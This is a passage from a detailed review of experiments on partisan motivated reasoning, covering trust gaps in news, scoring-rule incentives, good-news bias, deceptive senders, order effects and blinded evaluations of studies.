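| Participants | Payment | Correct when result was unwelcome | Correct when result was welcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against concealed carry | None | 41.0% | 55.5% | 14.4 points |
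| Against concealed carry | 10 cents | 57.0% | 53.1% | −3.9 points |
| In favour of concealed carry | None | 42.6% | 54.6% | 12.0 points |
| In favour of concealed carry | 10 cents | 40.1% | 54.0% | 13.9 points |

Opponents of concealed carry seem to have known the unwelcome answer but not reported it until they were offered money. Payment made no difference among supporters. In the third experiment, payment raised opponents' accuracy on an unwelcome result from 25.6% to 32.5%, though this effect is less certain, and it again made no difference among supporters. Expressive responding, in which people knowingly give the answer that suits their side, can therefore explain all of a partisan gap in one group but none of a similar gap in another.

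Khanna and Sood also asked participants to rate how convincing and well done the study was on a scale from 0 to 10, without paying for these ratings. Participants who had not been offered ten cents rated a welcome study 0.08 points higher than an unwelcome one, while those who had been offered it rated the welcome study 0.42 points higher. Khanna and Sood suggest that people who admit an unwelcome result then express their displeasure by criticising the study, so reducing bias in one answer increases it in another.

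The evidence for this shift is weak. The 0.42-point difference is statistically significant in a one-tailed test, but that doesn't show it is reliably larger than 0.08. The increase from 0.08 to 0.42 is 0.34 points, with a standard error of about 0.25 by a rough calculation from the reported statistics, so it could be due to chance.

If the shift is real, it could also occur in the median design, where participants likewise give a factual answer and then judge its source. Thaler pays for both answers, but the stakes are so small that expressive responding could still explain part of the gap.

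### Do scoring rules produce honest probabilities?

Thaler's payment for news assessments closely resembles the binarized scoring rule, in which a more accurate report gives a higher chance of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui introduced it in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* so that honest reporting would be the best strategy regardless of a person's attitude to risk. The mathematics is sound, but people do not always respond to the incentives as the theory predicts.

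In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the rule on a question with a known answer. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them to report it. Some students could see how each report would affect their chances of winning. Others knew only that an accurate report would give them the best chance.

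Students who saw the incentives gave a wrong probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the correct probability was not 50%, the error rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Students who saw the incentives also tended to err towards 50%. A third group learned about the incentives gradually from feedback after each round, and its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

The incentives tempt students to report less extreme beliefs than they hold. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance can report 80% and have a 96% chance of the prize if the urn is red, but only a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% lowers the first chance by 5 points, to 91%, and raises the second by 15, to 51%, while the overall chance of winning falls by just one point, from 84% to 83%. When Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs and offered students a choice between such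 pairs of chances, most still did not choose the best pair.

*Replication Report of “Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility”*, by Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 50%. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the binarized rule and another complex method with unpaid reports in an online experiment, and found that the complex methods did not always produce better data. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson review many other experiments on whether incentives that should produce honesty in theory do so in practice.

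Thaler shows participants a table of the points for every possible report, so they probably have the same temptation to be cautious and report closer to 50%. This caution cannot create a trust gap, because it pulls reports towards 50% after both welcome and unwelcome messages, but it would make a real gap look smaller. If participants moved each report 15% of the way towards 50%, a reported gap of 9.1 points would correspond to a gap of 10.7 points in their private beliefs.

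A real difference in confidence can shrink greatly in people's answers. Danz and colleagues asked men and women how likely they were to have come first in a contest of adding numbers, and adjusted the results for performance. Among participants who did not see the details of the incentives, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women. Among those who did, the difference was 4 points and could have been due to chance. Caution about probabilities therefore gives reason to doubt the exact size of Thaler's gap, but not its direction.

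### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition would be a question about the guess, asked before any message appears. A researcher could ask Walter how likely the murder rate is to be above 57, and pay him through a bet on the answer. If partisans give the pro-party side 50% on average but still show a 9-point trust gap, a misplaced guess cannot be the reason. If they give it 54.5%, Bayes' rule accounts for the whole gap. The researcher should ask for a probability rather than a choice of side, because even someone only 51% sure would choose the likelier side.

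However, a bet that leans towards the party would not show why, because Walter's wishes or intuitions might affect it just as they affect his assessment of the news. Asking people about either side of their own guess also resembles the question Gaertig and Simmons used, which changed people's answers. The question could influence later answers too, since someone who has just said 50% may want to be consistent. Only a random half of participants should therefore receive it.

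Other changes would test the remaining explanations:

| Possible cause of the gap | What a researcher could add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Further thought | Let people reconsider their guess before the message, then use the revised guess | The gap shrinks |
| Intuition about which side is right | Use the median design for winning margins between teams that participants do not support | People trust messages that favour the stronger team |
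| A hostile reading of "Fake News" | Give the sources neutral names and ask how often each would send either message | The gap shrinks, or depends on these expectations |
| Expressive responding | Randomly offer some people much more money for accurate assessments | The gap is smaller when more money is at stake |

Higher payment might also make people think harder, so a smaller gap would not prove that the original answers were insincere. A gap that stayed the same would be more informative, because it would be hard to explain by insincere answers.

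One check requires no new experiment. On the random-number question, a participant who guesses 70 should know that the number has a 70% chance of being lower. If the sources are equally likely, he should rate a "less than" message 70% likely to be true and a "greater than" message 30% likely. Comparing participants' actual assessments with these figures would show how much they respond to a guess they know is off-centre. If they hardly respond, small errors in political guesses are unlikely to explain the gap.

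The other check uses political questions that include a comparison figure, such as the murder rate of 54 before Obama took office. Some Republicans guessed that the rate fell, although Thaler assumes they would prefer that it had risen. These Republicans should find "less than" more convincing if intuition produces the gap, and "greater than" more convincing if a motive does.

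## On which subjects, and for whom, does the gap appear?

If the median design led people to trust any pleasant message, a gap would appear on every subject where one answer is nicer than the other. Thaler tested this with questions about the state of the world and found that participants trusted good and bad news equally on average.

### Good news about the world

Five of the questions had no obvious connection to party politics.

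| Question | Earlier figure shown | Correct answer | Good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths in the US in 2017 | 28,000 in 1997 | 22,300 | Lower |
| Americans' average happiness in 2018, from 0 to 10 | 7.18 in 2006 | 6.88 | Higher |
| Children with a form of leukaemia who survive five years | None | 68.8% | Higher |
| People in extreme poverty worldwide in 2015 | 1,897 million in 1990 | 731 million | Lower |
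| Battle deaths a year, 2004–2018 | 45,800 in 1989–2003 | 48,120 | Lower |

Thaler also classified the answers to five political questions as good or bad for the people concerned. High wage growth, for instance, is good news for workers under any president, but it is pro-party news for Democrats only if it happened under Obama and for Republicans only if it happened under Trump. This allowed him to separate the effect of good news from the effect of pro-party news.

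The data come from the July 2019 experiment and another in October 2019 with 508 new participants. Together they contain 5,692 assessments of good or bad news by 1,521 people.

| Messages compared | Trust gap in points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Good and bad news about the world | −0.2 (0.7) |
| Pro-party and anti-party news | 5.3 (0.8) |
| Good and bad news about one's own score | 8.5 (2.7) |

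The estimate is precise enough to rule out a gap of more than about 1.2 points in favour of good news, which is less than a quarter of the party gap.

An average gap of zero could result from optimists trusting good news more and pessimists trusting bad news more. If past wishes had shaped people's guesses, those who guessed too optimistically should have trusted good news more. On the non-political questions, they trusted good news 0.7 points less than bad news (standard error 1.7), and people who guessed too pessimistically trusted it 0.8 points less (standard error 1.3). On the political questions, however, the gap was 7.5 points for people whose guesses were too favourable to their party and only 0.4 points for those whose guesses were too unfavourable.

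The results count against the idea that people simply favour messages that match their general picture of the world. If they did, optimists should have preferred good news and pessimists bad news, even without wanting either to be true. However, people may have a much vaguer picture of infant mortality than of crime under Obama.

The lack of a gap also makes it unlikely that participants took "Fake News" to mean any source of unpleasant messages. It is weaker evidence against explanations that apply only to politics. Calling a report about infant deaths fake doesn't show loyalty to anyone, so we can't use these questions to measure how much of the political gap is expressive responding.

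The question on extreme poverty was an exception, with participants trusting bad news 11 points more than good news (standard error 3). A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, even with ten questions tested. Thaler suggests the question may evoke political concerns or comparisons with other people.

The scoring rule may be a better explanation. A guess more than 100 units from the answer scores nothing, and this question counts people in millions, so someone who guessed 900 million would have scored nothing. A participant who is unsure by several hundred million does best by guessing near the most likely value, which may not be the median. If her beliefs follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 1,500 million and a standard deviation of 500 million, her best-scoring guess is close to 1,333 million. She then thinks there is a 59% chance that the answer is higher, and Bayes' rule implies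 a gap of about 18 points in favour of bad news. Participants may not have worked this out, since the instructions told them to guess the middle of what they thought likely. But even a modest shift towards the best-scoring guess would produce the 11-point gap.

People did not favour good news elsewhere, perhaps because they didn't care about the answers or because they cared in a way that does not distort judgement. Thaler put related questions to two new groups in January 2020. In a survey of 167 people, 69% expected good news about the world to make others happier, and 10% expected this of bad news. In the other survey, of 303 people, 36% expected others to lean towards believing good news and 30% towards believing bad news. By comparison, 65% expected people to lean towards their own party.

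Thaler concludes that a belief's power to make people happy is not enough to produce motivated reasoning without something else, such as a link to self-image, identity or persuading others. The survey evidence is only suggestive, because respondents were asked about other people's reactions. Still, the conclusion would explain why Democrats might want to believe that few poor children escape poverty, as Thaler assumes in the political experiment. The belief may be attractive because it supports their side of an argument, even though it describes a worse world.

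### Men, women and their own scores

If susceptibility to motivated reasoning were a fixed trait, people who resist it on one subject should also resist it on others. *Gender Differences in Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2021) tested this by comparing men and women in the June 2018 experiment.

The comparison uses the question about how many of 100 other people a participant had outscored. The table covers 528 men and 447 women, but the trust gaps exclude participants without a party preference.

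| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People they expected to outscore, out of 100 | 44.5 | 55.3 |
| People they did outscore | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| Trust gap on their own score | 0.5 points | 11.8 points |
| Trust gap on politics | 9.5 points | 8.1 points |

Men and women differed by 11.3 points on the subject of their own scores, with a standard error of 3.5. On politics they differed by 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance, and none of the nine political questions showed a significant difference on its own.

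Women showed a clear gap on politics, so their near-zero gap on their own scores can't mean that they are immune to motivated reasoning. Thaler favours the explanation that both sexes are susceptible, but men find it more attractive to believe that they beat other people. However, the design cannot separate susceptibility from how much people want to believe something, so both could differ between men and women. Susceptibility could also vary by subject within the same person. Each participant judged only one message about their own rank, so some women's leaning towards good news may have cancelled out other women's leaning towards bad news.

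Misreported guesses could again explain the gap. Suppose a man's bounds are 12 places above and below his guess. If he modestly understates the rank he privately expects by just under three places, Bayes' rule produces a gap of about 12 points. But the men's reported guesses already overestimated their rank by almost six places, so they would have had to be even more overconfident in private. Thaler also found similar results among people whose guesses were exactly halfway between their bounds.

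The result may depend on the task. Participants competed on knowledge of politics and the United States, a contest that Thaler suggests people associate with men. He cites experiments by Coffman, Collis and Kulkarni in which how men and women differed in responding to feedback depended on whether the task was stereotypically male or female, although most of that effect came from Bayesian updating or mistaken priors.

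Comparing men with women doesn't show how the same person would respond if they cared more or less about the answer. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2024) varied how relevant a task seemed to people's self-image. They report that people gave substantially more weight to good news than to bad because they enjoyed believing they had done well. People who received more bad news also played down how much the task reflected on them. How much people want to believe something can therefore change during an experiment, which is another reason not to treat a trust gap as a fixed trait.

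Comparing topics could also help show how attempts to reduce motivated reasoning work. In July 2019, about two-thirds of Thaler's participants received such a treatment after their third round, but his good-news paper uses only their answers from before it, so it does not show whether the treatment worked. A treatment that lowered susceptibility in general should shrink the gap on people's own scores as well as on politics, while one that only made people care less about politics should leave the gap on their own scores unchanged.

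### Sources that are only sometimes right

Avtar and Ballyk asked participants how likely it was that a message about themselves had come from the more informative of two sources. This is closer to judging real newspapers, none of which is always right or always wrong. According to the summary in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, participants' answers were skewed towards what flattered them, especially when knowing the source mattered more for working out the truth.

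Such a test needs a different benchmark from the median design. Suppose, with made-up figures, that one source is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and that a participant is 70% sure she scored in the top half. The better source would send her good news with probability 66%, and the worse one with probability 54%. If she initially thinks the news is equally likely to come from either source, she should put the chance that it came from the better one at 55% after good news and 42.5% after bad news. Bayesian updating alone therefore produces a gap of 12.5 points. A researcher has to measure her prior belief about her score and subtract the Bayesian gap, which is zero only if that prior is exactly 50%.

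Thaler's model fits the finding that the source matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose the same two sources send good news to someone who thought she had a 50% chance of having done well. Learning that it came from the better source would leave her 90% sure that she did well, compared with 60% for the worse source. If the worse source were right 80% of the time, she would have much less reason to care which one had sent it. The median design is the extreme case, because knowing which source sent the message reveals the answer with certainty. If Avtar and Ballyk's result also holds in politics, the same motive should produce a smaller gap for outlets that readers think differ only somewhat in accuracy.

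It is less clear whether vaguer evidence generally leads to more motivated reasoning. Cefala and colleagues found more motivated reasoning on more complex topics. But *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* also describes a 2025 experiment by Hu and Papadokonstantaki, in which people favoured good news about themselves most strongly when they knew how accurate the feedback was, and showed no such bias when they were given no clear account of its accuracy.

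### Paying people to prefer an answer

Partisans differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, the economist Zhongheng Qiao avoids this problem by using money to create the wish. In March 2025, 193 students at Purdue University each judged 54 draws from urns. For each draw, the computer selected Urn X or Urn Y with known probabilities and tossed a coin to choose between two carts, each with its own versions of both urns. The student saw the colour of one ball and stated the probability that it came from an Urn X.

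In half the rounds, students earned five tokens whichever urn the computer had selected. In the other half, they earned 25 tokens if it had selected Urn X and five if it had selected Urn Y, so they had reason to hope for Urn X. The extra 20 tokens were worth about 13 cents. In both halves, accurate answers also raised their chance of winning an 80-token prize.

The same ball was often evidence for one urn if it came from Cart A and for the other if it came from Cart B. In one problem, both urns were equally likely. Purple balls made up 70% of Urn X and 25% of Urn Y in Cart A, but 35% of Urn X and 85% of Urn Y in Cart B. A purple ball therefore implies a 74% chance of Urn X if it came from Cart A, but only 29% if it came from Cart B. A Bayesian considers both carts and answers 49%. A "best-fit" reasoner notices that Cart B was more likely to produce a purple ball, ignores Cart A and answers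 29%.

In Qiao's model, a wish makes explanations that support the preferred answer seem to fit better. Suppose the wish multiplies the odds on Urn X by slightly more than 1.71. The Bayesian's belief in Urn X rises from 49% to 62%. The best-fit reasoner's belief jumps from 29% to 83%, because the wish changes how he reads the evidence and also makes him switch to Cart A as the better explanation.

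Qiao classified the students by their answers in the rounds where they had no preference, then measured how much those answers changed when Urn X paid more.

| Group | Students | Increase in belief in Urn X |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 193 | 1.7 points |
| Bayesian | 132 | 0.5 points |
| Best-fit | 33 | 8.4 points |

The remaining 28 students hardly moved from their priors. The increase among Bayesian students could be due to chance, but the difference between them and best-fit students was statistically significant. The difference remained significant when Qiao let the groups differ in how erratic their answers were, although this put 63 students in the best-fit group and reduced that group's increase to 4.9 points.

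The experiment compares each student's answer with the same student's answer to the same problem without a preference. This comparison does not assume that students follow Bayes' rule or report a true median, so it is more direct evidence that wanting an answer shifts reported beliefs. Hedging is unlikely to explain the result, because a cautious student would lower her reported belief in Urn X to make the accuracy prize more likely to compensate her if the computer had selected Urn Y.

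The effect is small, but it is not directly comparable with Thaler's nine points. Thaler's gap combines extra trust in welcome news with reduced trust in unwelcome news, whereas Qiao measured a shift in one direction. On Thaler's measure, Qiao's 1.7 points would be about 3.4. Thirteen cents is also a much weaker reason to prefer an answer than years of party loyalty.

The evidence that best-fit students switched explanations is weaker than the evidence that their beliefs changed. Qiao predicted larger effects in problems where even a slight wish would change the best-fitting cart. The estimates were in the predicted direction but were not significant.

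Students with stronger opinions on disputed economic questions were more likely to be best-fit reasoners, while scores on a set of reasoning problems made no clear difference. Strong partisans may likewise be more inclined to settle on a single explanation, which is another possible reason for their larger trust gap. The evidence is thin because the opinions came from an unpaid survey and Qiao did not study political news.

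### Senders who want to seem truthful

If people trust messages that suit their party, someone who wants to be trusted has a reason to send such messages. Thaler (2023), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, ran two experiments to test whether people do so.

The participants in the main experiment, in September 2021, were 750 American social media users recruited through Prolific. Half were senders and half were receivers. One question was whether undocumented immigrants in Texas had a higher or lower rate of violent felonies than US citizens. Receivers first stated how likely they thought each answer was. Senders learned the correct answer and chose a true or false message for each prior belief the receiver might hold. Some senders earned more if the receiver rated their message as likely to be true, while others had no financial stake in the rating.

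Senders with no stake sent false messages 21% of the time, and paying senders to seem truthful raised this by 7.3 percentage points (standard error 2.5). Paid senders were 7.1 points more likely to lie when the false answer suited the receiver's party than when the true answer did (standard error 3.2). This comparison holds the receiver's prior constant, so senders were not just repeating what receivers already believed. Senders with no stake did not respond to the receiver's party.

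An ordinary trust gap can be misleading because it may reflect what people already believed. When senders were paid to seem truthful, receivers gave pro-party messages a 58.4% chance of being true and anti-party messages 51.3%. Once Thaler accounted for receivers' tendency to believe their party's answer beforehand, this 7.1-point gap fell to 1.0 (standard error 1.3). Senders had expected a 30-point gap among receivers whose initial belief was 50%. They greatly overestimated the role of party, so their behaviour is evidence only of how people think partisans reason.

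To isolate motivated reasoning, Thaler ran another experiment in May and June 2021 with 50 receivers and 500 senders. Receivers gave their median and then saw both possible messages from a computer, one true and one false. A Bayesian would call them equally likely to be true. Among the 48 receivers with a party preference, 38.4% of answers favoured the pro-party message, 29.2% favoured the anti-party message and the rest called them equal. The difference is 9.1 points (standard error 4.2). Thaler notes that this is similar to his earlier gap, but the match is partly a coincidence, because this figure compares shares of answers and the earlier one compared average probabilities. The experiment still shows a gap in a small sample from outside Mechanical Turk.

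Senders in this experiment chose one of the computer's messages, and paid senders earned more when the receiver believed it. Paid senders were 14.5 percentage points more likely to choose the false message when it suited the receiver's party (standard error 4.5). On each political question, between 56% and 63% of senders gave up some potential earnings to be sure of learning the receiver's party. When Thaler randomly told paid senders the receiver's party, they chose false messages 6.5 points more often.

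If senders tailor their messages to a receiver's party, a Bayesian receiver should be more suspicious of news that favours that party. In the main experiment, paid senders who knew the receiver's party lied roughly 33% of the time when the false answer favoured that party and 26% of the time when the true answer did. By a rough calculation, a receiver who initially thought both answers equally likely should have given a pro-party message a 69% chance of being true and an anti-party message a 72% chance. Receivers did not anticipate the tailoring, and rated paid and unpaid senders almost identically.

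Their extra trust in senders from their own party was better founded. They rated political messages from those senders 6.0 points more likely to be true, and senders did lie less often to members of their own party (23% of the time) than to members of the other party (28%).

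## Can the test be run on ordinary political information?

Ordinary news does not come with a stated accuracy, and it never mentions the reader's own median. Without one of these, a researcher can't calculate what a Bayesian should believe after reading a story. But Bayes' rule implies that some changes, such as swapping the order of two pieces of information, should not affect the final belief. A researcher can make such a change for a random half of participants and compare the two halves' beliefs without knowing what either half should believe.

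### The same information in a different order

Suppose a voter learns that her party endorses a ballot measure, *e*, and reads a reason to support it, *r*. If *c* is the claim that the measure is good, then

$$P(e\mid c)\,P(r\mid e,c) \;=\; P(e,r\mid c) \;=\; P(r\mid c)\,P(e\mid r,c)$$

The left side describes a voter who learns the endorsement first, and the right side describes one who reads the reason first. The same equality holds if the claim is false, so both voters reach the same likelihood ratio and the same posterior.

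This is true even if the endorsement changes what the reason means to her. Little and Nunnari give an example in which a reason is decisive if the voter's party backs the measure and worthless if it does not. A voter who starts at 50% and reads a favourable reason first moves to 75%, because she does not yet know whether to rely on it. She then moves to 100% if her party backs the measure, or back to 50% if it does not. A voter who learns the party's position first stays at 50% until she reads the reason, and then reaches the same final belief.

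A motive can break this pattern. In Little and Nunnari's model, a voter who knows that her party supports a measure is more likely to take in reasons for it and to ignore reasons against it. A voter who reads the reasons first can't filter them this way, because she doesn't yet know her party's position. An endorsement should therefore have a larger effect on motivated voters if they see it before the reasons.

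Little and Nunnari tested this on 1,500 Democrats and Republicans, using six real state ballot measures such as Colorado's 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting. Each measure had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, or the reverse. Participants said how likely they were to vote for the measure. They then saw the endorsements and a short reason for or against it, in random order, and answered again.

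Many of the results looked like motivated reasoning. Participants rated reasons that agreed with their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their support by 11.9 percentage points, while a favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one raised it by only 5.5 points. But a Bayesian who thinks her party usually backs good policies would behave the same way.

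The order of the information made no detectable difference. The effect of an endorsement was 0.8 points smaller when it came first (standard error 0.9), although motivated reasoning should have made it larger. The result was similar for strong and weak partisans, and for a paid question about how many members of their own party would support the measure. Participants were no better at remembering phrases from welcome reasons when they had seen the endorsement first.

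This estimate is less informative than it looks beside the 12-point effect of endorsements, because a filter can act only on the reasons, which had little influence. Among people who saw the endorsement last, a favourable reason raised support by about 4 points compared with an unfavourable one. If people who already knew the endorsement had ignored every unwelcome reason, the effect of endorsements would have grown by about 2 points, half of that difference. The data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. By this rough calculation, the experiment rules out a filter that blocks most unwelcome reasons, but it could easily have missed one that blocks a third of them.

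The test also assumes that people don't reconsider what they have already read. A participant who learns that her party opposes a measure may still remember the three or four sentences she has just read in its favour and decide they were unconvincing. Her motive would then affect her final answer as much as if she had learned her party's position first.

### Arguing for a side

Little and Nunnari ran a second experiment, which left out the parties, with another 1,500 partisans. For each of three measures, they randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against it, and promised a bonus if their argument was more persuasive than another participant's. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the measure, and the others learned it afterwards.

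People who learned their side late were 7.1 points more likely to support the measure if they had argued for it than if they had argued against it. Among people who learned their side early, the difference was 11.8 points. This 4.7-point increase (standard error 1.3) is the order effect, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect was about half as large, but still significant, on the paid question about how other people would vote.

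The 7-point effect alone would be poor evidence of bias, because someone who spends several minutes thinking of reasons for a measure may find good ones. The order effect is harder for a Bayesian to explain, because everyone eventually had the same kind of information, a side, and an argument to write.

The researchers also asked for participants' views after each piece of information. Among people who knew their side, the gap between supporters and opponents widened by about 2 points as they read the second, third and fourth pieces, roughly half the order effect. Participants were also slightly more likely to use a helpful piece of information in their argument if they had known it was helpful when they read it. Little and Nunnari planned neither analysis in advance, so they treat the results as suggestive.

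The rest of the order effect may have a different cause. People who learned their side early could move towards it twice, when they learned it and when they wrote the argument, while people who learned it late did both at once.

Ordinary forgetting is another possible explanation, because the Bayesian prediction assumes that people remember everything when they give their final answer. People tend to remember items near the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle. Little and Nunnari therefore always put the endorsement or the assigned side first or last. This removes the disadvantage of a middle position, but it doesn't make the first and last positions equally memorable.

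If people give more weight to the latest information, that could hide a motive in the endorsement experiment, because an endorsement that came first would lose some of its influence. The data show slight signs of this extra weight. Reasons had an effect about 1 point larger when they came last, and endorsements 0.8 points larger, but both differences could be due to chance.

Memory is a less convincing explanation for the arguing experiment. Nobody could forget which side they had just argued for. Knowing the task in advance might help people understand and remember the information, just as vague instructions are easier to remember when the reader knows they describe doing laundry. But remembering everything better would make both favourable and unfavourable information count for more, and would not move people towards their assigned side. Memory could explain the order effect only if people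 better remembered the information that helped their side. The recall tests showed a difference of this kind, but it was only 1.7 points and could be chance.

A more serious doubt concerns the kind of motive the experiment created. A participant who wants to win a bonus has a practical reason to look for material that helps her argument, even if she doesn't care whether the measure is good. Her belief will shift if she later forgets that her search was one-sided. Little and Nunnari count this as motivated processing of information, but her motive is to win an argument, not to believe its conclusion.

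### Rating a study before seeing its results

Scientific journals sometimes judge a study's methods before anyone knows the results, so that reviewers can't favour results they like. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) used the same idea to test for partisan bias in four experiments with 4,010 people. Some participants rated the quality of a politically relevant study before they saw what it had found, and others rated the same study afterwards. The first group's ratings serve as an impartial benchmark.

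Celniker had described the method in a dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022). In one of its experiments, 466 people read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states. One state in each pair had the death penalty and the other did not. Participants rated the study's quality by answering eight questions on a seven-point scale, including whether ten pairs were enough. The study had found lower murder rates in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs.

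People's opinions of the death penalty had almost no effect on the ratings they gave before seeing this result. Among those who had seen it, each extra point of support, also on a seven-point scale, raised the quality rating by 0.26 points. Most of the difference came from opponents, who rated the study 0.93 points lower if they knew the result, while supporters rated it about the same either way.

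An experiment on trigger warnings, which alert readers to distressing material, gave a weaker result. Participants rated a study that had found that the warnings did not reduce anxiety. Each extra point of support for trigger warnings lowered the rating by 0.13 points among participants who knew the study's finding, and again had almost no effect among those who did not.

Celniker argues that people who want only the truth would not let a result affect their judgement of a method. This is convincing for some of the questions, since a sample of ten pairs of states is the same size whatever the study finds. But participants also rated how well the murder rate measures violent crime and how valid the results were, and a Bayesian may take a surprising result as a sign of poor measurement. Celniker averaged the eight answers, so the main results do not show whether the bias also affected the questions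 that a Bayesian would answer the same way whatever the result.

The experiments therefore needed to separate what people wanted from what they expected. Celniker asked participants at the start whether they supported the death penalty and whether they thought it deterred crime. Support for the death penalty would suggest a directional motive only if it had an effect among people with the same expectations.

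The two experiments produced different results. When Celniker included both measures in one analysis, expectations biased ratings of the death-penalty study, but the effect of support was not quite significant (*p* = 0.063). For trigger warnings, support biased the ratings and expectations did not. Celniker and Ditto conclude from all four experiments that preferences and prior beliefs each had an independent effect.

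That is better evidence of a motive than earlier experiments of this kind provide, but its strength depends on how accurately a single seven-point question measures a prior. Support and expectations were strongly correlated (0.72 for the death penalty and 0.62 for trigger warnings), so if people report their expectations imprecisely, some of the effect of those expectations will appear to come from support.

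### What people say they would believe

Another way to find out how far a fact should change people's minds is to ask them in advance what they would believe if they learned it. Under Bayes' rule, they should adopt that belief when they do learn the fact. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tested whether this holds for political opinions.

The 2,000 American participants each considered five of nine issues. On climate change, for example, they guessed how many of the past 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record. The researchers then told one group the correct answer, 19, and asked for their opinions about climate change. They asked another group what their opinions would be if they learned that the answer was 19, and asked the same about two other possible answers. A control group gave their opinions without being told any figure.

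People in the hypothetical group said that the facts would change their opinions, but people who actually learned the facts held almost the same opinions as the control group. This gap between predicted and actual change was largest for facts that did not suit the participant's side. When Lilley and Wheaton analysed the nine issues separately, the gap was statistically significant on five of them.

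At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group also learned the true figures. On the question they had answered hypothetically, they mostly kept to their answers. On a closely related question, they fell short by almost as much as people who had given no hypothetical answers. Someone who had said that a high number of hot years would convince them that the climate was changing might therefore accept that it was, without becoming more willing to support costly action. After a week, much of the shortfall had returned even on the question they had answered in advance, although the earlier answer still had some effect.

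Lilley and Wheaton deal carefully with distrust of sources. They ask participants to guess what NASA reports, rather than what is true, and then tell them what NASA reports. Someone who distrusts NASA can take that into account in both the hypothetical and the real answer. But participants could still doubt that the researchers were quoting NASA correctly, and that doubt would affect only their real answers.

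Even without any motive, people may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Participants who see three possible figures in turn may feel that they ought to give three different answers, even if they would hardly notice the figure in a news story. That would make them look more open-minded than they are in practice.

The larger shortfall for unwelcome facts is evidence against this explanation, but surprise could also produce it. Lilley and Wheaton call a fact unfavourable to a party's supporters if it is further from their typical guess than from the other side's, so unfavourable facts are also more surprising. If people promise larger changes of opinion in response to surprising facts, they can fall further short of those promises, whether or not they dislike the facts.

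Many of the questions were also about values, such as whether to raise taxes on the richest 1%. Bayes' rule does not determine how a fact about tax receipts should affect that opinion. The design tests only whether people are consistent. The results show that they are not, but not which of the two answers is more reasonable.

### Can researchers create or strengthen a motive?

The most direct test is to change what people want, or how much they think about it, without giving them any information. A Bayesian's beliefs should then stay the same. In a January 2020 experiment, Barron, Becker and Huck (*Motivated Political Reasoning*, 2022) asked a representative sample of Americans how likely six factual claims were to be true, including "Animals feel less pain than humans." They first asked a random group whether they agreed with moral statements on the same subjects, such as "It is wrong to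 eat animals."

The moral questions did not clearly change beliefs overall, but they pushed the left and right apart. On a five-point scale, the gap between the two sides was 0.27 points among people who went straight to the factual claims and 0.47 among those who first thought about their values. The increase of 0.20 points has a standard error of 0.07. Comparing Democrats with Republicans, or Clinton voters with Trump voters, gave similar results.

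Barron and colleagues also gave some participants a financial reason to change their beliefs. The page with the questions told these participants that they would have to divide $3 between themselves and a charity working on the issue. Deciding that animals feel little pain could have made it easier to keep the money. The participants did not change their answers, and the researchers infer that values are a stronger motive than money.

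A much larger experiment suggests that the polarising effect of such reminders is real. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, made an economic or cultural conflict more prominent to participants from a representative sample of 12,960 Americans, without giving them any news. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8% to 35%. The researchers attribute this to people identifying with one side of the conflict and adopting the beliefs they associate with it.

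However, a reminder can change which facts come to mind as well as what people want. A question about whether eating animals is wrong may remind a vegetarian of reports about slaughterhouses. A Bayesian with a perfect memory would already have taken these into account, but an honest person with an ordinary memory might not have. People may also adjust their answers about facts to match the moral opinion they have just given. Barron and colleagues' experiment does little to prevent this, because it used unpaid ratings of claims that are hard to check.

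Giving people a new allegiance avoids the problem of one-sided memories. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes a 2026 study that did this. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave more than 600 Americans a fake personality test and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements such as the claim that Spain had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. They accepted statements more readily when these favoured their team.

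Because participants were assigned to teams at random, both teams knew the same amount about Spain and Greece on average, so different priors can't explain the result. This is good evidence that allegiance alone can affect judgements of truth. But some participants may have favoured their team only because they thought the experimenters expected it, and the experiment can't show how much of the gap between real parties comes from allegiance, because it used teams created in a few minutes.

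Merola tries to create a motive and then measure its effect on political learning. He or she uses the needs to feel good about oneself and to belong, which may explain why people become attached to groups. More than 2,000 Americans answered a first survey. A week later, Merola gave some of them invented feedback that they had done well or badly, and others invented feedback that their answers were similar to or different from everyone else's. A control group received no feedback.

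Participants then played a paid game adapted from Hill's experiment. They received signals of known reliability about unemployment under Biden and Trump, and about the government deficit under Trump and Obama. If partisan beliefs protect self-esteem, people who have just been told they did badly should resist unwelcome signals more. Merola's conference abstract describes this plan but reports no results.

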